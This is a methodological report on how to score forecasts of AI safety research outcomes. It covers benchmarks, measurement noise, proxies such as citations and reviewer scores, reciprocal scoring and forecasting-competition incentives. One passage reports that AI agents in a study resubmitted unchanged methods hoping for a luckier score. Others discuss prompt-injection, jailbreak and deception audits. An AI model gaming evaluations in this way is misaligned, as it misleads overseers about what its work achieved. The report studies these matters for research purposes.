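Chen and colleagues also used their forecaster to clean training data. The forecaster predicted which failure modes would worsen after training on 1,000 ordinary conversations, and an AI classifier removed 244 conversations that showed the predicted behaviour. For comparison, Chen and colleagues removed 244 conversations at random. The table shows the average rise in misaligned answers after training, in percentage points.

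| Model | No filtering | Filtering with forecasts | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

This comes much closer to a decision loss than any of the three metrics. If these were the only three options, a developer who filtered with forecasts would have lost nothing on the first two models and 0.44 points on GPT-4.1, where deleting conversations at random worked better. Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for that reversal. They consider a change of half a point too small to matter, and only the reduction on Qwen3.5-4B exceeds that when compared with no filtering. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering with forecasts made no detectable difference compared with no filtering.

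Even perfect forecasts could have done little to improve these results, because the data contained little that could do harm. The results therefore don't show that the forecasts are bad. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the conversations with flattering business advice, filtering with forecasts reduced the rise in misaligned answers by 26% on one model and 59% on another. A forecast's value depends on the options available, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

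### Agreeing with researchers

TASTE tests agreement with researchers' preferences and has no experimental results. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two proposals could become a test pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. The proposal that researcher preferred became the right answer. The final test has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

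The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish the other models from chance. Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal as the researcher 77% of the time. According to the paper's summary, this rises to 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

The lowest-scoring model agreed with the researcher only about 41% of the time. A model that reliably scored below chance would still be useful, because a funder could reverse its choices. But with only 92 pairs, 41% could be luck, and a score would have to be below about 40% to make luck unlikely.

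The human figure measures how much researchers agree with one another, so it can't show that they are better than Fable 5 at predicting which research will succeed. Suppose a model always chose the more successful proposal. If the researchers' preferences matched the results 60% of the time, this model would score 60%, the same as Fable 5. That assumption isn't too harsh on researchers, since a majority vote of experts in the study by Wen and colleagues picked the better idea in only 48.9% of pairs.

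Researchers' preferences also reflect more than their forecasts. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the disagreements in the discussions came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. A researcher may think a project will probably fail and still prefer it because its success would matter more. This is a sensible way to choose research, but a test based on these preferences rewards a model's accurate forecasts only if the model also weights projects by the researcher's priorities.

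The test's results are particularly odd when two proposals answer the same question. Each proposal responds to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answers its question, but found that the models still gave this too much weight. A funder who has asked for proposals on a specific problem might want that emphasis. The result is weak evidence because it rests on only 18 pairs, but these pairs are the closest TASTE comes to a choice between techniques for the same failure.

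TASTE suits a funder who wants an AI model to stand in for human reviewers. UK AISI had more than 800 applications, so a model that predicted which ones its reviewers would like could save it a lot of time. The reviewers' judgment would determine whether those were also the applications that would make AI safer.

### Picking the winner of two research ideas

Wen and colleagues use results instead of opinions. Each of their pairs comes from a single published paper and has about three benchmarks on average. Their system is GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy on newer ones from about 52% to 77%. Its accuracy was 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, some generated by AI.

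The comparison with human experts is much smaller, with 45 pairs. The 25 experts spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The system was right on 29 pairs and the experts' majority vote on 22. The most accurate experts on each topic, chosen with hindsight, were right on 27.

Mule and colleagues built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, with one benchmark per pair. They used 10,619 pairs for training and 869 for testing. After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, while GPT-5 was right on 61.1% without this training. The paper includes no human comparison.

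Both research teams show each pair to the model twice, in opposite orders, and mark it correct only if the model picks the right idea both times. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25% rather than 50%, while always picking the idea with the longer description would score about 50%. A model that gives consistent answers on 80% of pairs, and is right on three quarters of those, would score 60%, or 70% if the inconsistent pairs counted as ties worth half a point, as in pairwise accuracy with ties. Requiring the right pick both times rewards consistency as well as knowledge. It also makes the comparison with the human experts slightly unfair to the AI system, because the experts saw each pair only once.

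### What a win-or-lose label discards

Suppose idea A beats idea B by 1 point on two benchmarks and loses by 20 points on a third. Wen and colleagues would label A the winner, although B is 6 points better on average. They also drop pairs that end in a tie. If many safety techniques do nothing, ties between them would be common, and a funder would want to know about them. Labeling the better idea also doesn't show whether either idea beats the current method.

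Mule and colleagues keep some information about the margin. They sort pairs by the gap between the two scores and leave out pairs with a gap of less than 0.8. They measure the gap in standard deviations of the scores on that benchmark. Weighting each pair by its gap gives the last row of this table.

| Gap in standard deviations | Test pairs | Trained Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 494 | 70.9% | 61.9% |
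| About 2 | 284 | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| About 3 | 91 | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| All pairs | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| All pairs, weighted by gap | | 79.9% | 60.4% |

The weighting slightly helps the trained model because most of its mistakes are on close pairs, which count least. GPT-5 is no more accurate on pairs with wide gaps than on close ones.

The weighted scores can also be converted into a decision loss. Someone who picks one idea from each pair by following the trained model loses at most 0.31 standard deviations per pair on average, compared with at most 0.61 for following GPT-5 and 0.77 for choosing at random. The figures for the two models are upper limits because the strict rule counts inconsistent answers as wrong choices.

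Weighting pairs by their gap can erase a difference in accuracy. Mule and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to reason before answering. One used only reinforcement learning, and the other first imitated written explanations. The first got 632 pairs right (72.7%) and the second got 620 (71.4%). But the second did better on pairs with a gap of about 2, so both versions have exactly the same weighted score, 74.7%. A user who can choose only one idea from each pair therefore has no reason to prefer the version with the higher accuracy.

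The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 also disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Mule and colleagues didn't exclude close pairs from this second test, so it was harder for both. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that a model trained on published benchmarks will be good at comparing safety techniques.

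### Forecasting the size of a change

In Ning and colleagues' test, a forecaster reads about a machine learning model and a planned change, such as stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple), and predicts how much the change will raise or lower performance. The forecaster gives a best estimate and an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. The 336 cases come from simulated learning problems, predictions of whether molecules are toxic, and predictions from tables of data.

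They score the estimate by absolute error and the interval by the interval score. For an interval from L to U and a result y, lower is better and

score = (U − L) + 10 × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

If the interval is 2 to 12 points and the technique gains 15, the score is the width of 10 plus a penalty of 10 for each of the 3 points by which the result misses the interval, or 40. Raising U by a point adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 10 if the result is at least a point above U. Raising U therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a result above U falls to 10%. The same argument applies to L, so forecasters do best by setting L and U so that they think the result has a 10% chance of falling below L and a 10% chance of exceeding U. A laboratory that adopts a technique only if it is 90% sure that the benefit exceeds the cost needs L.

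The intervals in the experiments with tables were far too narrow. They contained the result only 46% to 54% of the time, depending on what else the forecaster had read. A laboratory that relied on the lower end of these intervals would have adopted many changes it should have rejected.

Ning and colleagues tested whether an AI agent's explanation of a planned change helps another AI model forecast the result. They compared forecasts made with no explanation, with the right explanation, and with one written for a different run of the same experiment. In the toxicity experiments, the average errors were 0.0206, 0.0204 and 0.0202, so the wrong explanation did as well as the right one. Either explanation reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by about 60%, but a funder would be mistaken to take this agreement as a sign of accuracy.

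The forecaster can use a good explanation. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it in notes whether the true relationship in the data was a straight line or a curve, and its average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The agents' own explanations apparently contained little information of this kind.

A single task can change whether a forecaster has a lower average error than a forecast of "no change". Across the 24 prediction tasks with tables, the forecaster's average absolute error without explanations was 0.0837, compared with 0.0834 for always predicting zero. One task, on Brazilian house prices, supplied only 6 of the 144 cases but more than a third of the forecaster's total error. Without that task, the forecaster's error was 0.0550, about 7% better than the 0.0591 from predicting zero. A funder who cares about the total gain may want large effects to count for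 more, but one who wants a forecaster for typical techniques should divide each error by the usual size of effects on that task.

The forecaster was no more impressive at predicting only the direction. It was right 63.2% of the time, while always predicting an improvement would have been right 62.5%. Ning and colleagues point out that ranking experiments by forecast would also require a rule that weighs costs against benefits, but they don't test one.

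### What nobody has measured yet

**None of these tests reports a decision loss for choosing among safety techniques.** Chen and colleagues' filtering experiment measures the effect of acting on forecasts, but the choice was which conversations to delete. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas, but acknowledge they haven't shown how well this would work.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures the value of research choices more directly, though for general AI research. AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended problems and decided which experiments to run. The same AI coder ran them for everyone, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. The score depends on how much computing a researcher needs to match the best expert. Matching that expert with half the computing gives a score of 2, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error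 from 1.15 to 4.37. The score also includes skill at interpreting results, so it isn't a pure measure of forecasting, but a funder can easily translate its unit into money.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* may already contain the best material for a similar test of safety forecasts. It has results for about 150 training methods against each of ten failures, and the AI agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The study compares methods rather than forecasts, and the closest thing it has to forecasts is the agents' shortlists. These are hard to score because the methods ranked below first place have no result unless the agent returned to them later.

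An evaluator could still use the study's results to score new forecasts. The forecasters could be people who haven't read the study or AI models trained before its publication. They would read descriptions of the methods and predict how much of the gap to a perfect score each method would close. The evaluator could then compare the same forecasts with about 1,500 measured effects, using squared error, Kendall's tau and a decision loss.

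To calculate decision loss, the evaluator would assume that a laboratory could do only a few of the 150 runs. Suppose the best method for a failure closes 80% of the gap, and the best of a forecaster's top five closes 65%. The loss for five runs is then 15 percentage points. Choosing five methods at random would include the best one only 3% of the time. Averaging the loss over all ten failures would make the comparison depend less on one lucky pick.

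The same data could also give a score in computing time, as in TasteVal. A laboratory testing 150 methods in random order would reach the best one after about 75 runs on average, which is 38 hours of training on one chip. If it instead followed a forecaster's ranking that placed the best method 15th, it would reach that method in 7.5 hours.

The next such study could collect forecasts with almost no extra work. Each researcher who contributes an idea already expects it to work, and would only have to write down how large an improvement they expect. Having them also forecast the results of the other researchers' ideas would show whether people who can invent a method can also pick the best one from a list.

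## How far can noisy or proxy results be trusted to score forecasts?

Laboratories estimate failure rates from a limited number of test runs, so the measured effects that this report has so far treated as the truth contain random error. If a model fails 20% of the time, a rate measured over 50 runs has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 5.7 percentage points. Reducing this to 2 points takes 400 runs.

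### What noise does to each metric

Suppose one technique truly cuts failures by 3 points more than another, and the laboratory measures each effect with a standard error of 2 points. The measured difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, so the worse technique will look better about 14% of the time. Over many such pairs, even a forecaster who always knows the true order will score only about 86%, which is the highest attainable score, or noise ceiling.

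Noise also makes forecasters look more alike. If measurement reverses a pair with probability e, and a forecaster names the truly better technique with probability a, the expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

When e is 14%, a forecaster with a true accuracy of 60% scores 57%, and one with 70% scores 64%.

With squared error, by contrast, noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected score. If the true effect is μ and the measurement has a standard error of σ, a forecast f has an expected squared error of (f − μ)² + σ². In the running example, a standard error of 2 points raises the three forecasters' expected scores from 132, 10.6 and 42 to 136, 14.6 and 46. On any single set of measurements, noise still favours forecasters who happened to err in the same direction as the noise. Forecaster 2's lead of 31.4 over Forecaster 3 has a standard deviation of 13.3, so noise would reverse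 it about 1% of the time.

The same noise lowers Forecaster 1's expected tau from 1 to 0.93. Most of that loss comes from B and C, whose effects differ by only 2 points and are measured in the wrong order 24% of the time.

An error in the untrained model's failure rate affects rank measures less than squared error. If the laboratory overestimates that rate by 2 points, every technique appears to work 2 points better than it does. The order of the techniques stays the same, but squared error now favours forecasters who overestimate how well techniques work. Testing more techniques doesn't fix this, because every comparison uses the same wrong rate, so it is worth measuring the untrained model with many more runs than any single technique.

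Decision loss depends on the best measured result, which is usually partly luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the top score among their roughly 150 methods per failure is too high for this reason. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, the best would appear about 5 points better than average, and any forecaster would seem to lose about 5 points. A monitor in that study detected cheating by AI agents in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The remedy is to remeasure the forecaster's choice and the apparent best method, and to calculate the loss from the new results only.

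### Correcting for noise

An evaluator can drop pairs whose measured effects are close, as Otis did in one comparison. But the remaining pairs are easier to forecast, so scores are comparable only between forecasters judged on the same pairs. Weighting each pair by the difference in measured effect also reduces the influence of close pairs, and it needs no cut-off.

The evaluator should also report the noise ceiling. Calculating it from the measured differences overestimates it, because noise spreads the measured effects further apart than the true ones. Measuring every technique twice works better. If noise reverses each pair with the same probability e, two independent measurements agree on a pair's order with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement on 76% of pairs then implies an e of 14% and a ceiling of 86%. This estimate is still somewhat too high if some pairs are much closer than others.

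For squared error, the evaluator can subtract the noise variance, σ², from everyone's score. Techniques with noisier measurements should also get less weight.

### How many techniques are enough?

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster can do well by luck. For someone who orders n techniques at random, Kendall's tau averages zero and has a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

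For ten techniques this is 0.25, so tau must be at least about 0.5 before luck is an unlikely explanation. In the running example, which has five techniques, 5 of the 120 possible orders score at least as high as Forecaster 2's 0.8.

The overlap between pairs, which made Otis's results look too precise, also greatly reduces the effective number of pairs here. A tau based on all 45 pairs from ten techniques is only as precise as one based on 16 independent pairs. The 1,225 pairs from 50 techniques are equivalent to about 105 independent pairs.

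On 92 independent pairs, a guesser's accuracy has a standard error of 5.2 points. It is larger if the pairs share items, as they do in TASTE. To tell two forecasters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ apart, each needs about

n = (1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent pairs, where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. For accuracies of 60% and 70%, n is about 356. If noise reverses 14% of pairs, it rises to about 720. Giving both forecasters the same pairs helps a lot. If they disagree on only a quarter of them, just under 200 pairs are enough.

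Some metrics also need much less data than others to detect skill. Suppose there are 50 techniques, and forecasts and effects follow bell curves with a weak correlation r. The ordinary correlation will typically be about r√49 = 7r standard errors above zero. The technique with the highest forecast will have an effect only about 2.25r standard deviations above average. The data needed depends on the square of the ratio of 7r to 2.25r, so judging forecasters by their top pick takes about ten times as much data as judging them by correlation.

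| What the evaluator scores | Data needed, compared with ordinary correlation |
|---|---|
| Kendall's tau over all pairs | 1.1 times |
| Average effect of the top 5 of 50 | 3 times |
| Pairs that share no techniques | 4.9 times |
| Effect of the top 1 of 50 | About 10 times |

**The metric closest to a funder's decision can waste the most data.** With few results, a funder who plans to back one technique may choose a better forecaster by scoring forecasts for all the techniques. This assumes that forecasters who rank all the techniques well are also good at finding the best one. Ordinary correlation also loses its advantage over tau when a few extreme results dominate, because tau limits their influence.

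### Cutting effects into "worked" and "did not work"

Turning measured effects into labels throws away more data. If the threshold for success is a 10-point cut, cuts of 11 and 40 points both count as successes, while cuts of 0 and 9 count as failures. Noise also makes labels near the threshold unreliable. A technique with a true effect of 11 points, measured with a standard error of 2, has a 31% chance of being labelled a failure.

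The choice of bar also changes the base rate, which is the share of techniques that succeed. The table assumes that true effects follow a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are both 5 points, and it leaves out noise.

| Bar for success | Base rate | Brier score of always forecasting the base rate | Data needed, compared with keeping the effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% | 0.25 | 1.6 times |
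| 10 points | 16% | 0.13 | 2.3 times |
| 15 points | 2% | 0.02 | 7.6 times |

A Brier score of 0.10 would be excellent with the lowest bar but terrible with the highest, so scores from tests with different bars mean little without their base rates.

Statistical significance is a poor threshold because the effect needed to reach it depends on the size of the test. If the standard error is 2 points, an effect must exceed 3.9 points to be significant, and about 58% of these techniques would pass. If the standard error is half a point, the effect only has to exceed 1 point, and 79% of the same techniques would pass. Chen and colleagues added a minimum effect size to AlignmentForecastBench because their test could detect shifts of about half a percentage point.

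The simplest solution is to keep the measured effects and score forecast distributions with the CRPS, which scores them at every possible success threshold. If forecasters have given only probabilities, the threshold should be the smallest effect that would make the technique worth adopting.

### Citations and reviewers' scores

Some tests have no measured effects and instead use a proxy, something easier to observe that should correlate with the value of the research. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It began with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published in early 2024 and each cited at least 20 times, and kept 38 about improving mathematics, coding and reasoning. AI models read a summary of each paper's idea without its results and chose between two papers at a time. *TastyBench* turned those choices into a ranking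 and compared it with the papers' citations per month over their first 15 months.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that only citation velocity mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 0.525 when it was given each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results. These models are about a year old. With 38 papers, a correlation needs to exceed roughly 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance.

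Using citations as a proxy is a bigger problem than noise. *TastyBench* warns that citations may reflect the fame of a paper's authors or their access to computing power. Its papers were all published successes, so it can't test whether a model recognises ideas that will fail, and it has no human scores for comparison. Citations would be an even worse guide to safety techniques, because a laboratory may use a technique internally without publishing anything, and a well-known failure can attract many citations.

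*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the soundness scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Soundness here means that the planned experiments can properly test the hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed the research plan behind each paper, leaving out the results. The benchmark labels a plan "high soundness" if its paper's mean score was 3 or more, and "low" if it was 2 or less. It excludes papers with scores in between and papers on which reviewers disagreed, which leaves 1,099 of 35,209 submissions.

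On average, twelve AI models approved 74% of the low-soundness plans and 92% of the high-soundness ones. When told to reject by default, they approved 20% and 36%, respectively. The stricter instructions raised the models' threshold for approval but didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad.

Reviewers had seen the results, so their scores may partly reflect whether the idea worked. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without results, with one researcher per plan. Their figures imply that the two sets of labels agree on 260 plans, or 80%, when chance alone would give 56%. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would score only 80% against the reviewers. The researchers rejected 50 of the 119 plans that reviewers considered sound. The reviewers' labels don't fully explain the models' excessive approval, because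 the models also approved 65% of the plans that the researchers considered unsound.

Reviewers' scores are a better proxy than citations for deciding which proposals deserve a test, partly because Ho and colleagues checked them against a second set of judgments. But removing the middle scores makes the forecasting task easier than a funder's, since many applications are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A high score for soundness also doesn't mean that a technique works, because a well-designed experiment can show that it does nothing.

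A proxy has to be very good before success at predicting it proves much. Suppose a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of r₁ with the proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of r₂ with the true value. The correlation between the predictions and the true value can then be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If both correlations are 0.5, this range runs from −0.5 to 1, so the forecaster could do worse than random guessing. If both are 0.9, it runs from 0.62 to 1.

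### Do small models and narrow tests give the right order?

Even a carefully measured effect is a proxy if the laboratory cares about a different model or a wider range of behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether the effects of the methods their AI agents found would carry over. For all ten failures, the selected method still beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't run the lower-ranked methods on the larger models, so one of those methods might have beaten the selected one there.

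Results from a single benchmark carried over much less well. When agents tried to reduce prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing) and saw scores from only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. In an experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests), three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no average difference on the others. A forecaster could therefore predict the results of one such benchmark perfectly without knowing whether a method reduces prompt injection or jailbreaks more generally.

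Scores from several benchmarks were more reliable, but mainly for separating bad methods from decent ones. For two failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri to compare methods from different places in the benchmark ranking. In Petri, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation.

| Place in benchmark ranking | Deception, Petri score (lower is safer) | Prompt injection, Petri score |
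|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method did about as well as the winner. With only four methods per failure, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit stops growing in the middle of the ranking or just grows more slowly. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't get much credit for ordering the top half of such a list correctly. In another experiment, on sycophancy, agents that had to propose unusual methods found one that beat the original winner on the benchmarks but did worse than it in the Petri audit.

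Safety training that helps smaller models may harm much more capable ones. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested whether models that process both images and text notice the dangerous consequences of a request. Conventional safety training helped less as models became larger, and it made Qwen3-VL's results worse. A written "safety constitution" improved one of the same model's safety scores by 50.8%. Anyone who used the results on smaller models to score forecasts of the training's effect on Qwen3-VL would have favored forecasts of improvement.

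A laboratory can measure this problem by testing a few techniques on both small and large models. These should include some from the middle of the small-model ranking, because testing only the top techniques can't show whether the ranking stays the same on large models.

### When the result may never be seen

Some effects may never be measured. A funder might want to know how much a technique reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, but Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that many such questions resolve only when it is too late.

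An ordinary track record can favour the wrong forecaster when events are rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that a decade passes without one, and someone who said 0% every year will then have a better Brier score than someone who correctly said 2%. Accuracy on other questions may not identify the better forecaster either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 38 of 172 questions had resolved. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks, so it couldn't be used to decide whose views to trust.

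*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) suggests using the method to judge ways of reducing existential risk, which is close to what a safety funder needs.

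The method depends on that expectation. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of three people estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could win by all doing careful research and saying 500 million, or by all saying zero without doing any work. But if everybody knows that at least one of them will do the research, and expects careful research to lead to the same number, they can no longer expect to win by saying zero.

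Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that did resolve, such as the oil price and the number of Covid cases on a date a few weeks away. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for forecasts close to the real results, the second for forecasts close to those of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower is better.

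| Group | Error of the best estimate | Error of the whole forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Forecasters' best estimates were as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under scoring against results, and both methods clearly beat the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the second measure, but that measure is flawed because it adds up the squared distances between the result and five percentiles of the forecast, so forecasters do best by giving the same number for all five. The typical range was wider in the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions, so this group may simply have been more willing to admit uncertainty.

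The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to look things up. It doesn't show that the method works when the skilled group is itself wrong, which is the main objection to it. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is t, they expect the other team to say m, and they give weight α to being right and weight π to the prize. With squared penalties, their best report is

(αt + πm) / (α + π).

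A forecaster may think a technique does nothing but expect the others to say it cuts a risk by 20%. If the prize matters nine times as much to that forecaster as the truth, they should report 18%.

Skilled groups sometimes share large errors. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% probability, and the experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Under squared error against the actual outcome, a forecast of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' forecast. If forecasts were scored against the superforecasters' answer instead, the 50% forecast would have had a penalty of 0.23, and a copy of their answer would have had no penalty.

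In a second study by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams hadn't communicated, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83, which is promising. But the forecasters also expected about 280,000 Covid deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. There were almost 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. An error in the overall level may leave the ranking of policies intact, but the teams' agreement didn't reveal the error.

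Agreement can also come from a shared source. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that forecasters could match the scientific evidence by finding the same leading paper and repeating its results. Another concern in the post is that teams will ignore private knowledge that they don't expect the others to have. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help with an unpopular argument that everyone has heard and most reject. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

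Safety funders should therefore use reciprocal scoring only for the part of a question that no experiment can answer. For example, forecasters could predict how much a technique will reduce deception in a test and, separately, how much that reduction would lower the risk of a catastrophe. The funder could score the first prediction against the test result and use reciprocal scoring only for the second. Funders could also ask forecasters for their own belief alongside their prediction of the other team's answer, which would reveal disagreement that the prize would otherwise hide.

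## What goes wrong when forecasters compete, or when only the chosen interventions are tried?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But forecasters competing for a prize, or to be the one the funder hires, need to outscore everyone else, and honest forecasts may not give them the best chance of doing that.

### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

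Suppose three people forecast whether a technique will succeed, and the one with the lowest Brier score wins a prize. One of them believes the chance is 60% and expects the others to say 50% and 70%. If the technique succeeds, the 70% forecast will beat an honest 60%, and if it fails, the 50% forecast will, so an honest forecast can't win. A forecast of 71% would win if the technique succeeds, which this forecaster believes is 60% likely, and would raise their expected Brier score only from 0.240 to 0.252.

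Even a small prize can lead forecasters to exaggerate. If the funder pays each forecaster £1,000 × (1 − Brier score), someone who believes 60% but reports 71% loses about £12 on average. A bonus of just over £20 for first place would make the exaggeration worthwhile.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They find that such forecasters typically do best to report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. They also show how a decision maker can adjust the reported probabilities to correct for this, but a funder would need some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win.

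A single prize can also go to the wrong person. Suppose 20 techniques each have a 50% chance of success. One forecaster knows this and says 50% every time, for a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Ten others know nothing and say 40% or 60% at random. Each has an expected score of 0.26 but a 25% chance of beating the first forecaster by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is 94%. With 200 techniques that chance is still about half, and it falls below 1% only with about 1,000.

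Competition doesn't have to cause this problem. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* proposes paying each forecaster according to how far their score is above or below the average of the others' scores. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so they still do best by being honest. Metaculus's Peer score uses the same principle. The proposed payments add up to zero, so the funder can add a fixed fee for each forecaster and know the total cost in advance.

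A funder with only one job or prize to give can use a lottery, as Witkowski and colleagues (2021) propose in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The funder holds a separate lottery for each technique after seeing its result. Let R be one minus a forecaster's Brier score on that technique, and n the number of forecasters. Each forecaster's chance of winning the lottery is

(1 + own R − average R of the others) / n.

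The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. Because the chance of winning each lottery rises in proportion to R, forecasters do best by being honest, as long as they believe the techniques' results are independent. In the example with three forecasters, a forecaster who honestly reports 60% has a 33.7% chance of winning, compared with 33.3% if they report 71%.

The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it also makes the result depend much more on luck. Suppose one of two forecasters has a Brier score that is better by 0.05 on average. That forecaster wins each lottery 52.5% of the time, so has only about a 69% chance of winning the prize after 100 techniques. If the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across techniques, comparing their average scores on the same 100 techniques would identify the better forecaster 99% of the time. The lottery would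 need about 1,100 techniques to reach 95%.

### The results that never arrive

A funder who tests only the technique with the highest forecast never learns how the others would have done. In the running example, a funder who follows Forecaster 2 tests B, gets a result close to the forecast, and never discovers that A was better.

Even honest forecasts will look too high if the funder tests only the top ones. Suppose ten techniques have true effects with a mean and standard deviation of 5 points, and a forecaster's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5. If the effects and errors both follow bell curves, the highest of the ten forecasts will average 15.9 points, but the true effect of that technique will average only 10.4. Shrinking the forecasts, as described in the section on real experiments, removes this bias.

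Testing only the technique with the top forecast also makes comparisons between forecasters unfair. Suppose a second forecaster is just as accurate and makes independent errors, but the funder chose the technique using only the first one's forecasts. On that technique, the first forecaster has an expected squared error of 46 and the second has 25. The funder would be inclined to switch to the second forecaster, whose forecasts would look just as bad once the funder used them to choose.

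Testing several of the top techniques helps less than it seems, because their forecasts are similar. If forecasts and effects have a correlation of 0.5 across all techniques, it is only about 0.23 among the tenth with the highest forecasts.

### How a score can reward sinking the better technique

Forecasters can also exploit the fact that only the chosen technique will get a result. Suppose an expert believes technique A has a 50% chance of success and technique B a 10% chance. The funder will try whichever has the higher forecast and give the expert a Brier score for that technique alone.

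| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Technique tried | Chance of success | Expert's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 10% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

Lower scores are better, so the expert gains by getting the better technique rejected. The false forecast for A doesn't hurt the expert's score because nobody tests A.

An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worst at 50%. If most safety techniques have less than a 50% chance of success, the more promising ones are also harder to predict, so the score gives experts a reason to steer funders away from them. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe an extreme case in which the best action has an uncertain outcome and another action is certain to end badly. An expert paid by the Brier score will recommend the second action because its result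 is predictable.

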